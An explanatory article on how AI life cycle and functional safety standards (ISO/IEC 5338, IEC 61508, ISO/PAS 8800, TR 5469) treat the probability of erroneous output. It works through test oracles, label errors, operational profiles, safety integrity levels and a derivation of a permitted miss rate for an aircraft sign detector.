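# Measuring the probability of erroneous output in AI systems

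## What the life cycle standard asks for

The error probability of an AI system is the chance that it produces an erroneous output, meaning one that fails the stated criterion of correctness, on the inputs that arise in a given kind of use. A camera system that misreads one number plate in fifty on a certain road has an error probability of 2% on that road. ISO/IEC 5338, an international standard on developing and running AI systems, identifies error probability as worth measuring. A joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) prepared the standard, whose full title is *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023). The Bureau of Indian Standards has an identical national edition, *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — AI System Life Cycle Processes*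 (2024).

Clause 6.3.7 adopts the measurement process of two older standards and adds two sentences. Under the first, if an AI system is related to safety, "processes for AI-specific measurements shall be considered (e.g. probability of erroneous output)", which is a weaker duty than a requirement to measure. The clause recommends the same processes for other AI systems. The second sentence covers drift, a change over time in the inputs or in what the right output is. Organisations can measure and correct for the drift of a model, the part of the system that computes an output from an input.

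### The measurement process

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, 2023) defines a life cycle as the evolution of a system from conception through retirement. This life cycle standard lists the processes an organisation works through over that span, from contracting with a supplier to disposing of the system, and gives the purpose, outcomes, activities and tasks of each. It does not prescribe a development method or a particular sequence of stages. A buyer and a supplier can base an agreement on it, and an assessor can compare a company's practice with it. Its companion for software, ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, has the same process model and shares most of its activities and tasks.

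ISO/IEC 5338 builds on 15288 and 12207. It keeps many of their processes unchanged and amends others for AI. It also adds three: acquiring the knowledge that goes into a model, preparing its data, and checking the model continuously once it is in use. Measurement is one of the older processes. The 15288 and 12207 versions apply in full, and the two sentences about AI add to them.

Most of what clause 6.3.7 requires is not specific to AI, so the meaning of "measurement" has to come from the general measurement process. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939, *Systems and software engineering — Measurement process* (2017), describes that process in detail. *Measurement*, a reference article for systems engineers by Roedler, Bruno and colleagues, divides it into four activities. Management commits people and tools to the work and undertakes to use the results; someone plans the measures; someone collects and analyses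 the data; and the organisation periodically checks whether the measures are still the right ones.

Planning starts from an information need, which is what a decision-maker has to know to manage a goal or a risk. The planner then chooses base measures, each quantifying one attribute of the thing under study, and combines them into a derived measure. An indicator relates the derived measure to the information need using decision criteria, such as a threshold beyond which somebody has to act.

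An annex to ISO/IEC 5338, also included in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition, contains an example that fits this scheme well. A system marks regions of wind turbine blades for manual inspection. The information need is whether inspectors can check only the marked regions without missing too many defects. If a blind test uses blades with 400 known defects, and 384 of them lie in marked regions, those two counts are the base measures. Their ratio, 96%, is the derived measure, which the annex calls "coverage". The annex gives 95% as an example of the minimum, so the system meets this criterion for going into operation. A second criterion allows the system to mark no more than 20% of the regions, because marking the entire blade would give perfect coverage without reducing the inspectors' work.

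Coverage of 95% means missing 5% of defects. The annex therefore already contains an error probability, at least for one kind of error, with a limit and an associated decision, whereas Clause 6.3.7 only names the quantity.

Roedler and colleagues list two relevant pitfalls: collecting figures without knowing why anybody needs them, and looking for a single measure that suits every project. Someone who reads "probability of erroneous output" in the clause and reports a percentage, without knowing what decision it should inform, has fallen into the first pitfall and possibly the second.

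### What the clause leaves open

Clause 6.3.7 contains no formula. This matters because even the simple count above yields different probabilities depending on the denominator. If the blades had 10,000 regions and each defect lay in its own region, the 16 missed defects would be 4% of the defects but only 0.16% of all the regions judged. Both figures are correct, so a supplier could report either.

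The clause also sets no threshold. Clause 6.4.3, on system requirements, comes closer. It advises organisations to consider what level of correctness they want from a model and for what range of inputs, and gives the example of a model that tells a cat from a dog in 90% of daytime photographs that show the whole animal. This is a good pattern for a requirement because it specifies the task, the rate and the conditions together. The 90% is only illustrative and does not come from an analysis of what happens when the model is wrong.

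The life cycle standard also gives no test method, and neither do the standards it builds on. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15939 contains no catalogue of measures and leaves the choice of measures and methods to its users. These omissions are defensible, because a document that covers both fraud detection and automated vehicles could hardly set one limit or one test for both. However, two organisations can follow the clause faithfully and produce figures that nobody can compare.

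The stronger duty depends on whether an AI system is "related to safety". Clause 3, which covers definitions, defines only "knowledge acquisition" and otherwise imports the vocabulary of four other standards. One of these, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288, defines safety as the expectation that a system will not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Clause 3 does not settle how closely a system must be connected with such a state to count as "related".

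The introduction to ISO/IEC 5338 hints at two meanings of "safety-related". It names health care and traffic control as areas related to safety, which suggests that a system's field of use decides whether it qualifies. But it also refers to ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that appeared in India as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). Functional safety is only the part of safety that depends on protective and control systems working correctly. A typical example is the light barrier that stops a metal press when a hand comes near. In that field, a safety-related system is one that carries out a function needed to reach or keep a safe state.

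The wording of the clause leaves unclear whether the stronger duty covers a model that books hospital appointments. It does if the test is field of use, because the model works in health care, but not if the test is functional safety, because the model carries out no protective function. More guidance on functional safety is being drafted, including ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, a set of worked applications on which comments closed on 11 April 2026.

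In safety engineering, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as the moving press, and risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, and adds in a note that people often express it as a combination of consequences and likelihood. The error probability is of interest because it affects the probability of harm, but it does not measure severity. An error rate of 2% means some mislabelled holiday photographs in one product, but could mean a train entering an occupied stretch of track in another. The probability of harm also depends on whether a person or device catches an erroneous output in time.

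### Why a trained model needs such a measure

The clause gives no reason for measuring. Clause 6.3.4, on risk management, has a similarly structured provision that does give a reason. It requires the organisation to keep an audit trail for an AI system related to safety, and this can also be a recommendation for other systems. The stated purpose is accountability. Readers have to infer the reason for measuring from other parts of the standard, chiefly clause 6.4.11 on verification.

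Verification in ordinary engineering means comparing a system with its specification. NIST's *Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), a guide from the US standards institute, reprints the statement in an earlier edition of 15288 that the purpose of verification is to provide objective evidence that a system fulfils its specified requirements. The tester states the expected result beforehand, runs the procedure and compares the results. For example, if a program charges children under twelve half the fare, its specification gives the right fare for every age, and any wrong fare is a defect that a programmer can trace to a line of code and fix. Where a specification is complete, it determines whether the output for any input is right, although specifications have gaps and nobody tests every possible input of a large program.

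Nobody can write down such a specification for telling cats from dogs in photographs. Instead, developers collect pictures labeled with the right answers and run an algorithm that adjusts the model's parameters, which are its internal numbers, until its outputs match those answers as closely as possible. These labeled examples, called training data, are the closest thing to a specification. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of TR 5469 lists the lack of a specification in advance first among the problems with verifying AI systems.

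Clause 6.4.11 draws the practical conclusion. Programmers write traditional systems to behave exactly as defined, whereas developers build AI models to approximate the desired behaviour, and for this reason organisations should verify the models statistically. The clause also explains why the obvious alternative, reading the code, does not get far with a trained model. The learning algorithm is often part of a ready-made library. What determines the behaviour is the parameters, and even where a reviewer can read them it is very hard to judge whether they are correct. (The argument has less force for heuristic models, which ISO/IEC 5338 also covers. There people write the knowledge down explicitly, often as rules, and reviewers can at least read it.)

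To verify a model statistically, testers run it on new examples whose right answers they know, called test data, and count its errors. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes test data from validation data, which developers use to tune a model and choose the best of several candidates. Testers need new examples because a model can do very well on the ones it learned from and poorly on others, a failure known as overfitting. Counting errors on the training data would mostly measure how well the model had learned those examples.

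Test data can mislead even when it is separate from the training data. Clause 6.4.8 gives the example of a model trained to recognise wolves from labelled pictures. All the wolf pictures were taken in winter, so the model learned to detect snow. Test pictures from the same collection would also have contained snow, and the model would have had a low error count on them but failed on wolves photographed in summer. The standard therefore advises collecting test data from a different source. A specification that defined the task by the animal and not the background would also have made the mistake clear, but the labelled pictures did not distinguish the two.

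Clause 5.1 of the standard describes the decisions of machine-learning systems as "inherently probabilistic", which can be misread as meaning that every model has a random element. Some do, but many return the same output every time they receive the same input. If the wolf detector was one of these, it would have been wrong about a given summer photograph on every attempt. For such a model, chance only affects which photograph it receives next, so its error probability depends on both the model and the conditions in which it is used. The wolf detector might have had a very low error probability in a forest under snow and a very high one by June, with no change to its parameters.

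## What counts as an erroneous output

An output is erroneous if it fails the criterion of correctness, regardless of what happens afterwards. If a camera frame shows a person and the detector reports none, the output is erroneous even if nobody is harmed. Safety engineers use other terms for the cause of such an output and for its possible consequences.

### From fault to harm

Suppose an automated car is driving at night towards a person in a dark coat standing in its lane. The developers trained its detector on very few pictures of dark clothing at night, and the resulting weakness in the model is the fault. In one frame the detector reports an empty lane, which is an erroneous output. If the car then does not brake, the driving system has failed. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) uses the definition of failure from the vocabulary standard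 ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, under which a system fails when it loses the ability to perform a required function or cannot perform it within specified limits.

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety in electrical and electronic systems, defines a hazardous event as an event that may result in harm. For example, a car not braking for a person ahead is a hazardous event. The standard defines harm as injury, or damage to property or the environment. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 reprints both definitions.

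An erroneous output often causes no harm. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023) point out in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, a method for analysing errors in automated driving, that one missed detection may cause only a momentary lack of braking, which the car can make up for by braking harder afterwards. At ten frames a second, the car in the example travels 1.4 metres between frames. If the detector misses a person ahead for two full seconds, the car travels 28 metres and may reach the person, though they may still step aside.

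Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time for which a detector misses an obstacle during an approach. An error probability per frame does not capture such patterns. If a detector missed a person in 5% of frames and the misses were independent, the chance of missing that person throughout a given run of ten frames would be about one in ten trillion. But a cause such as a dark coat persists from one frame to the next, so a detector that misses a person once will often miss the same person again.

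Standards define "error" and "fault" differently. In ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, an error can be a human action that produces an incorrect result, and a fault is how that error appears in the software, so the error comes first. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, defines an error as a discrepancy between a computed value and the "true, specified or theoretically correct value". Such an error can result from a fault. An erroneous output is an error in the ISO 26262 sense.

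### What testers compare the output with

A test oracle is the source of information used to decide whether a test output is right or wrong. For a program that computes fares, the oracle can be the specification. For a detector, it is usually a label, such as a box that an annotator drew around a person. Where a system replaces expert judgement, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems* (2024) recommends that a panel of experts review the results. The oracle can also be a later outcome, such as whether a borrower repaid a loan.

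For some tasks, the outcome is an unreliable test of whether an output was erroneous. Czarnecki and Kuwajima note that perception has a ground truth, meaning a right answer to compare with, but that prediction and planning do not. A model that predicts the movements of other cars should cover all the likely ones. If it rules out a plausible turn, the prediction is wrong even if the other car drives straight on, but a tester who looked only at the outcome would count it as correct.

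Sometimes testers can find errors without knowing the right answer. In metamorphic testing, another method in the ISO/IEC guidance, they check how outputs should relate to each other. If a detector finds a person in a picture but not in its mirror image, at least one of the two outputs is erroneous. (Two matching outputs prove little, since both can be wrong.)

Labels are the most common oracle for trained models, but annotators make mistakes. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (2022), known as TS 4213, warns that differences between annotators can be significant in fields such as medicine. It mentions Cohen's kappa, which measures how much annotators agree beyond chance. High agreement suggests that labels are correct but doesn't guarantee it, because two annotators can make the same mistake, such as overlooking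 a dark coat.

Wrong labels can make a model's measured error rate much higher than its true error rate. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures, and each either shows a person or does not. The labels are wrong for 200 pictures (2%), and the model is wrong for 100 (1%). If these mistakes are independent, the label and the model are both wrong on about two pictures, where they give the same answer and the model's output is counted as correct. That leaves 198 pictures where only the label is wrong and 98 where only the model is wrong. All 296 are counted as errors, so the measured error rate is 2.96%, almost three times the true rate. A perfect model would have a measured error rate of 2%.

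The mistakes may well not be independent, especially if the model learned from the same annotators' labels. In the extreme case, all 100 of the model's errors match wrong labels. The test then records 100 errors, or 1%, which happens to be the true figure, but all of them are correct answers and the test misses every real error. The usual remedy is to have someone recheck the pictures where model and label disagree. This would find 98 of the 100 real errors if the mistakes were independent, but none in the extreme case, and the tester would conclude that the model made no errors.

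### Misses and false alarms

A false negative, or miss, occurs when the detector reports no person in a frame that contains one, and a false positive, or false alarm, occurs when it reports a person in a frame that contains none. Accuracy, which TS 4213 defines as the number of correctly classified samples divided by all classified samples, counts both errors equally. The invented figures below are for two detectors, each tested on 1,000 frames with a person and 9,000 without.

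| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| People missed | 90 | 10 |
| False alarms | 10 | 90 |
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Share of people missed | 9% | 1% |
| Share of empty frames with a false alarm | 0.1% | 1% |

Detector A misses nine times as many people as Detector B, so B is less dangerous as long as a miss is on average worse than a false alarm, which is likely for people in the road. False alarms can also cause harm. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, applies ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles, to a stop-sign detector. A car that brakes for a sign that is not there risks a rear-end collision, and may provoke the driver behind into suddenly overtaking. Hawkins therefore sets separate requirements for missed signs and false ones. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025)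 likewise treats a false confirmation and a failure to confirm as mutually exclusive malfunctions of a sign detector in an emergency braking system.

Accuracy is even less informative when one class is rare. If one frame in a hundred contains a person, a detector that never reports a person is 99% accurate. TS 4213 therefore also defines recall, the share of actual positives that the system finds, and specificity, the share of actual negatives that it classifies as negative. The probability of a miss is one minus recall, and the probability of a false alarm is one minus specificity.

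Developers can often exchange one kind of error for the other without retraining. Many detectors compute a score and report that a person is present when the score exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold produces fewer misses and more false alarms, so an error probability is incomplete without the threshold at which it was measured. The ISO/IEC guidance advises developers to settle such thresholds with the business users, which is sensible because the choice depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

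### Errors in numbers

When a model estimates a quantity, such as the distance to a sign, its output almost never equals the true value. Somebody has to choose a tolerance, or almost every output would count as erroneous. Hawkins requires the system to place stop signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. If five estimates are off by 0.3, 0.8, 1.1, 1.5 and 4 metres, two of them are erroneous under that tolerance. Three would be erroneous with a tolerance of one metre, and only one with a tolerance of two metres.

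The tolerance has to depend on how the estimate will be used. Hawkins cares about position because a car can brake abruptly when it mistakes a sign meant for vehicles leaving the motorway for one that applies to it. The tolerance could be wider where signs stand far apart. Overestimating the distance to a person is usually worse than underestimating it by the same amount, which may justify a tighter limit on overestimates.

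A count of outputs outside the tolerance also leaves out the size of each error. An estimate off by 1.3 metres counts the same as one off by 40 metres, so the count should be reported with another figure, such as the largest or average error. Yes-or-no detections can also involve a hidden tolerance, because a tester has to decide how closely the detector's box must match the annotator's for both to count as the same person.

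### Whether a deterministic model has an error probability

One objection to error probabilities is that if a model always gives the same output for the same input, there is nothing for a probability to describe. IEC 61508 gives this objection some support by defining a systematic failure as one related "in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate. On this view, engineers should find and remove the cause, and use probabilities only for parts that wear out. TR 5469 notes that people often call the outputs of AI systems probabilistic even though the algorithm is deterministic.

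The objection is right about the model and wrong about the measure. As with the wolf detector, the chance lies in which input arrives next. Let Q(x) be the probability that input x arrives, and let e(x) be 1 if the model's output for x is erroneous and 0 if it is correct. The error probability p is then

p = Σ Q(x) · e(x),

where the sum runs over all possible inputs. The model and the criterion of correctness fix e. The conditions of use fix Q, which engineers call the operational profile: the range of inputs a system meets and how often each kind occurs.

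Suppose a detector misses people in 0.5% of daytime frames and 4% of night-time frames. For a commuter service whose frames with people are 90% daytime, the miss probability is 0.9 × 0.5% + 0.1 × 4%, or 0.85%. For a delivery service whose frames with people are 80% night-time, it is 3.3%. Both services use the same model, so a single figure from a supplier is incomplete without the mix of daytime and night-time frames behind it. For the same reason, TS 4213 calls for test data that represent the intended use.

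TR 5469 notes that developers set the boundary of a system's domain either as a space of inputs or as a profile of real-world usage. A statement that a car may drive by day and by night defines a space of inputs, and both services described above fit it. The error probability cannot be computed from that statement alone, because it depends on the proportions of day and night driving, which only a profile gives.

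Part of the objection still holds. The figure of 0.85% is an average over many encounters, but the chance that the car fails to detect the person in the dark coat may be close to 100%. An attacker can also choose inputs that cause errors. TR 5469 describes stickers on physical objects that make a model's result diverge sharply, and a profile drawn from ordinary traffic can't be used to estimate how often someone will use one.

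Some systems have a second source of chance. A language model usually computes a probability for each possible next piece of text and draws one at random, so it can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The draft ISO/IEC standard *Quality models for AI systems* exists partly because AI systems do not always return the same output for the same input. The formula still holds, but e(x) becomes a probability between 0 and 1.

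Two systems with the same error probability p can behave differently. One might always be wrong on a tenth of yes-or-no questions and always right on the rest, while the other is wrong 10% of the time on every question. Asking each question once will show an error rate of about 10% for both. If the user asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, the second system's error probability falls to 2.8%, provided its answers are independent, while the first system's stays at 10%. Testers have to repeat questions to tell the two systems apart.

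### The terms in the standards

The standards don't share a term for an erroneous output. IEC 61508 distinguishes systematic failures from random hardware failures, such as a memory chip wearing out. If a self-driving car hits a person in a dark coat because of how its model was trained, the failure is systematic, because only a change to the model or its surroundings can remove the cause.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), deals with functional insufficiencies in systems where nothing has broken, and excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. A functional insufficiency is either a gap in the specification or a "performance insufficiency". *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) quotes the standard's definition of the latter as a limitation of technical capability that contributes to hazardous behaviour or to an inability to deal with foreseeable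 misuse. The term therefore refers to a weakness in the detector, not to its output. The erroneous output occurs when a triggering condition, such as a dark coat at night, activates that weakness.

This definition depends on hazardous behaviour, which the standard in turn explains through functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions. *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) therefore criticises the definition as circular. The definition is also narrow. If a detector mistakes a roadside statue for a person and the driving is unaffected, the output is erroneous but is not evidence of a performance insufficiency under this definition.

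"Output insufficiency" comes closer. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers undesired safety-related behaviour due to output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors of AI elements. Because it lists output insufficiencies separately from systematic errors, the missed person counts as an output insufficiency here, although IEC 61508 would class the resulting failure as systematic. Hawkins makes the same distinction, and leaves hardware failures and systematic faults in the computing platform to other analyses. A supplier's assurance that a detector has no systematic errors could therefore rule out such misses in the IEC 61508 sense but not in the ISO/PAS 8800 sense. The terms may change, as ISO marked ISO 21448 for revision in October 2025 and ISO/PAS 8800 in February 2026.

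The quality standards, by contrast, cover harmless errors as well as dangerous ones. ISO/IEC 25059 uses the term "functional correctness", which its draft second edition defines as the degree to which a system provides correct results with the needed degree of precision. A note adds that AI systems do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances. Neither the definition nor the note includes a number. The European standards body CEN is adopting the draft as *Quality models for AI systems* (2025). Voting on the draft ended on 12 March 2026, and the 2023 edition remains the published one.

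TS 4213 supplies the counts and ratios, but only for classification. The 2022 edition, which ISO/IEC confirmed in 2025, remains current. A draft successor, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), reached registration on 29 May 2026 and extends the methods to regression, the estimation of numerical values. Of the classification measures, the closest to an error probability is one minus accuracy, which is the share of test outputs that are erroneous. Whether it also estimates the error probability in use depends on the labels and on how well the test data match the operational profile.

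## How a safety target becomes a permitted error probability

A safety target limits how often something dangerous may happen, such as a car failing to brake for a person. A detector's developers need a limit on something they can count, such as the share of images in which it misses a person. To convert the first limit into the second, engineers have to make assumptions about how often people appear, how many images the car takes of each person, and what the rest of the car does with the detector's outputs.

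The target often comes from a comparison with people. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) describes studies in which the target is for self-driving cars to be as safe as human drivers, or a hundred times safer, in measures such as deaths per mile. In the paper's own method, engineers look for deviations from normal operation that could lead to a hazard and draw them as a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that can cause an unwanted event. They then derive a limit for each component from the limit for the whole system.

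### Errors per input, per demand and per hour

The error probabilities given so far are per input, such as one image. Safety engineers more often work per demand, meaning each occasion on which a protective function has to act, such as when the pressure in a boiler rises above its limit. They also use failures per hour, which is a frequency and not strictly a probability.

Omron's *Does The Mode Of Operation Affect How The Safety Integrity Level*, a help page from a maker of industrial controls, gives the conversion for a function that acts rarely:

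PFDavg = h / d

Here PFDavg is the average probability of failure on demand, h is the rate of hazardous events and d is the rate of demands. Suppose the pressure in a boiler gets too high once every two years, and the owner can tolerate one hazardous event in 1,000 years. Then h is 0.001 per year, d is 0.5 per year, and the shutdown function may fail on up to 0.2% of demands.

*Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) applies the same idea to learned models. Its criteria come from a specification for safety-critical sensors, because a model's output, like a sensor's, varies with the environment. The permitted error probability is L/D, where L is the highest acceptable number of dangerous failures per hour and D is the number of requests per hour. If L is one failure per million hours and a car meets a person in its path once every 100 hours, the model may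 fail in at most one of 10,000 encounters.

The permitted error probability depends heavily on what counts as a request. A camera running at ten frames a second takes 36,000 frames an hour, so if every frame were a request, the same L would permit only about three errors in 100 billion frames. The limit doesn't need to be that strict, because a single missed frame rarely matters.

Converting a per-frame error rate into an hourly rate by multiplication is no more reliable than the reverse. Suppose a car encounters 1,000 people for 20 frames each, and its detector misses the person in 1% of frames. The detector will miss the person in about 200 of the 20,000 frames, whether or not the misses are correlated. But the number of people it misses in every frame could be anything from zero to ten. That number will almost certainly be zero if the 200 misses are scattered at random, but it will be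 ten if the misses all come from encounters with the same ten people in dark coats.

Counting each missed frame as a dangerous failure gives 200 failures, which is too many in both cases. If the misses are assumed to be independent, the expected number is practically zero, which is wrong in the case of the dark coats. The per-frame rate is the same in both cases, so it isn't enough to calculate the number of dangerous failures. Engineers have to measure failures per encounter, or model the correlation between misses, before they multiply by encounters per hour.

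### Safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 groups its targets into four safety integrity levels (SILs). *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016) describes a SIL as a target probability of dangerous failure for a defined safety function. *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) explains that the standard uses a probability per demand for functions that have to act no more than once a year, and an hourly frequency for those that act more often or continuously.

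| SIL | Low demand: average probability of dangerous failure per demand | High demand or continuous: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The boiler's limit of 0.2%, or 2 × 10⁻³, falls in SIL 2. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020), which applies these levels to AI, notes that the low-demand scale lets assessors judge a rarely used system per use rather than per hour.

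The numbers in the two columns differ by a factor of 10,000 because their units differ, although *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* calls the continuous targets more demanding by that factor. A year has roughly 10,000 hours, so a function that faces one demand a year and fails on one in 10,000 demands has 10⁻⁴ failures a year, or 10⁻⁸ an hour. For that function, the upper limits for SIL 4 in the two columns, 10⁻⁴ per demand and 10⁻⁸ per hour, are therefore equivalent.

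For hardware, the two measures are still not directly convertible, as *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* warns. A shutdown valve can seize while idle and stay seized until the next inspection or demand, so its probability of failing on demand depends on how often it is tested. For a valve with 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, that probability is about 0.5% with yearly tests and about 0.04% with monthly ones. A trained model does not deteriorate between inspections, so its error probability per demand stays the same as long as the mix of inputs does. Multiplying that probability by the number of demands per hour gives the hourly error rate.

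### Random failures and systematic faults

Under IEC 61508, engineers calculate failure rates for hardware but not for software, because a program has only systematic failures. For hardware, they use records of how often many identical parts fail to calculate whether a safety function meets its target.

According to Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean In The Context Of Safety Integrity*, which reproduces an explanation by the IEC, random hardware failures are generally the only failures for which engineers can show with numbers that they have met the targets in the table. For software, they use development techniques suited to the SIL, and assessors judge qualitatively whether those techniques were good enough. "SIL 3 software" therefore means software developed with techniques suited to a SIL 3 function, not software measured to have fewer than 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour.

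A learned model fits neither treatment well. It has no parts that wear out, so it has no hardware failure rates to put into the calculation. Careful development does not guarantee an acceptable error rate, because a team can follow every step correctly and still produce a detector that misses one person in a hundred.

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Heidy Khlaaf objects to applying the hardware treatment to software. She argues that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help uncover the design problems behind systematic failures. She considers hardware techniques even less suitable for machine learning because the models are so large and complex. Her point about design problems is convincing, since a miss rate of 1% does not reveal that dark coats are the cause. But engineers can look for causes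 and also measure a rate.

*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) assigns both probabilities and rates to perception failures, such as missing an object. It cautiously counts a very large measurement error as a failure too. The Bureau of Indian Standards text of TR 5469 calls it "relatively novel" to extend the assumptions about random hardware failure to the environment in which an AI system works. Where nobody can prove that a core function is correct, TR 5469 has engineers derive an acceptable failure rate from the goals for the whole system and justify it.

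A draft third edition of the standard's software part, on the website of the British standards body BSI, sorts software into three technology classes and refers readers to TR 5469. Under that report, existing safety standards are enough for Class I, Class II needs additional methods, and no sufficient methods are known for Class III. Deep learning models are more likely to fall into Class II or III.

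### A sign detector for taxiing aircraft

Aviation has the same division. Its guidelines for airborne software deliberately avoid failure probabilities and rely on a rigorous development process. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai of NASA's Ames Research Center nevertheless derives a permitted error probability for a neural network, using an aircraft emergency braking system as his example. He adapts and in places corrects an earlier assessment of such a system by Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024), *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*.

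While the aircraft is taxiing, the system's camera films the scene ahead, and the network reports whether each image contains a No Entry sign, which marks an area the aircraft must not enter. A simple program collects 12 successive reports and confirms a sign if enough are positive. A controller then triggers an alert to the crew. The system can also brake by itself, but Pai leaves that function out.

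In aviation, the permitted probability of a failure depends on how severe its worst credible effect would be. Pilots still have to look out for the signs themselves, and the alert is extra protection in case they are distracted. A failure of the alert therefore counts as minor, a category that includes failures that slightly increase the crew's workload. The limit for minor failures is 10⁻³ per flight hour.

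**The network's share.** The 2024 assessment used a fault tree to allot 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system misses because of the network. This is a tenth of what a limit of 10⁻³ per hour would allow over the assumed average flight of four hours. The assessment then halved the figure because it assumed that a flight passes two signs on average. Pai keeps the result, 2 × 10⁻⁴, and states it per flight or per taxi operation. The halving spreads the allowance over two signs, so the result makes more sense as a limit per sign.

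Pai assumes that the camera works and is calibrated, that images arrive uncorrupted and in order, and that processing them adds nothing misleading. He also assumes that nothing else in the scene could pass for a No Entry sign. The analysis covers only approaches where a sign is present, so every error is a missed sign.

The figure of 12 images comes from the time available to detect a sign. At the top taxiing speed of 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, an aircraft travels 46 metres during the pilot's three-second reaction time. Braking to a stop at 6 metres per second squared takes another 20 metres. If the network can first be expected to detect a sign at 85 metres, about 19 metres remain, or 1.2 seconds, which is enough for 12 images at ten a second.

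**The calculation.** Let p be the chance that the network misses the sign in one image, and assume that misses are independent. In the version Pai specifies, the program confirms a sign if at least 6 of the 12 reports are positive. The system therefore misses a sign when the network misses it in 7 or more images:

P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to i = 12

C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the 12 images. The sum reaches 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124, which is the limit on the network's error probability per image. Pai sets a stricter requirement of 0.1 for the miss rate in testing, which corresponds to a recall of at least 0.9. At that rate the sum is only 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of what the objective allows. (How many images a test needs is a separate question.)

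The network can miss a sign in one image out of eight even though the system may miss only one sign in 5,000, because the system fails only if the network misses the sign in at least seven of 12 images. The chance that it misses seven particular images is 0.124⁷, or about one in two million. There are 792 ways to choose seven images out of 12. Multiplying by 792 and by the chance of hits in the other five images, then adding the rarer cases of eight or more misses, gives a total of about one in 5,000.

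The permitted error probability also depends on requiring six positive reports to confirm a sign. If one were enough, the network could miss almost half of all images and the system would still meet the objective, but a single false detection would also trigger an alert. The calculation does not include false alarms, which Pai left for later work. He acknowledges that this makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

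### Expected loss and failure probability

Safety engineers want to know how often a model fails, but machine learning theory deals with expected loss. A loss function assigns a penalty to each output, and the expected loss is the average penalty over all the inputs the model will receive. Pai proves that for yes-or-no classification, the expected loss equals the failure rate under zero-one loss, which is 1 for an erroneous output and 0 for a correct one.

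Let f(x) be the model's output for input x, let y be the correct output, and let P(x, y) be the probability that the two occur together. As in the earlier formula for the error probability, e(x) is 1 if the output for x is erroneous and 0 otherwise, and Q(x) is the probability that x arrives. The proof takes three steps:

1. By the definition of an average, the expected loss is Σ e(x) · P(x, y), summed over all x and y.
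2. Since e(x) does not depend on y once x is given, it can move outside the sum over y. This leaves Σ e(x) · [Σ P(x, y)], where the inner sum runs over y.
3. Adding up P(x, y) over all y gives Q(x), so the expected loss is Σ e(x) · Q(x), which is the probability that f(x) differs from y.

The average of a list of zeros and ones is the share of ones, so Pai can state the limit of 0.124 as a requirement on the network's expected loss, which developers can estimate from test data. With other loss functions, the expected loss may not equal the probability of error. Developers usually train classifiers with a loss function that also penalises correct answers given with low confidence, and an average loss of 0.124 under that function would not mean that the network misses 12.4% of signs.

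The result also supports Pai's unusual decision to include the network's insufficient performance in the fault tree. Recommended practice in aviation is to include only hardware failures with known rates. Pai argues that a fault tree can work with any failure probability, and that the distribution of inputs gives the network one.

### Exposure and independence

The derivation is only as reliable as its assumptions about how often the aircraft meets a sign and how misses are related. An error in the first assumption matters fairly little. If a flight passed 20 signs instead of two, the allowance per sign would be ten times smaller, but the limit on p would fall only from 0.124 to about 0.087. Because a failure requires at least seven misses, a small reduction in p greatly reduces the system's probability of failure.

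The statistical model matters more. Pai reports that the 2024 assessment used a Poisson distribution, an approximation for counts of rare events, and allowed a miss probability of 0.19 when confirmation required five positive reports. With these values, Pai's binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, twice the limit.

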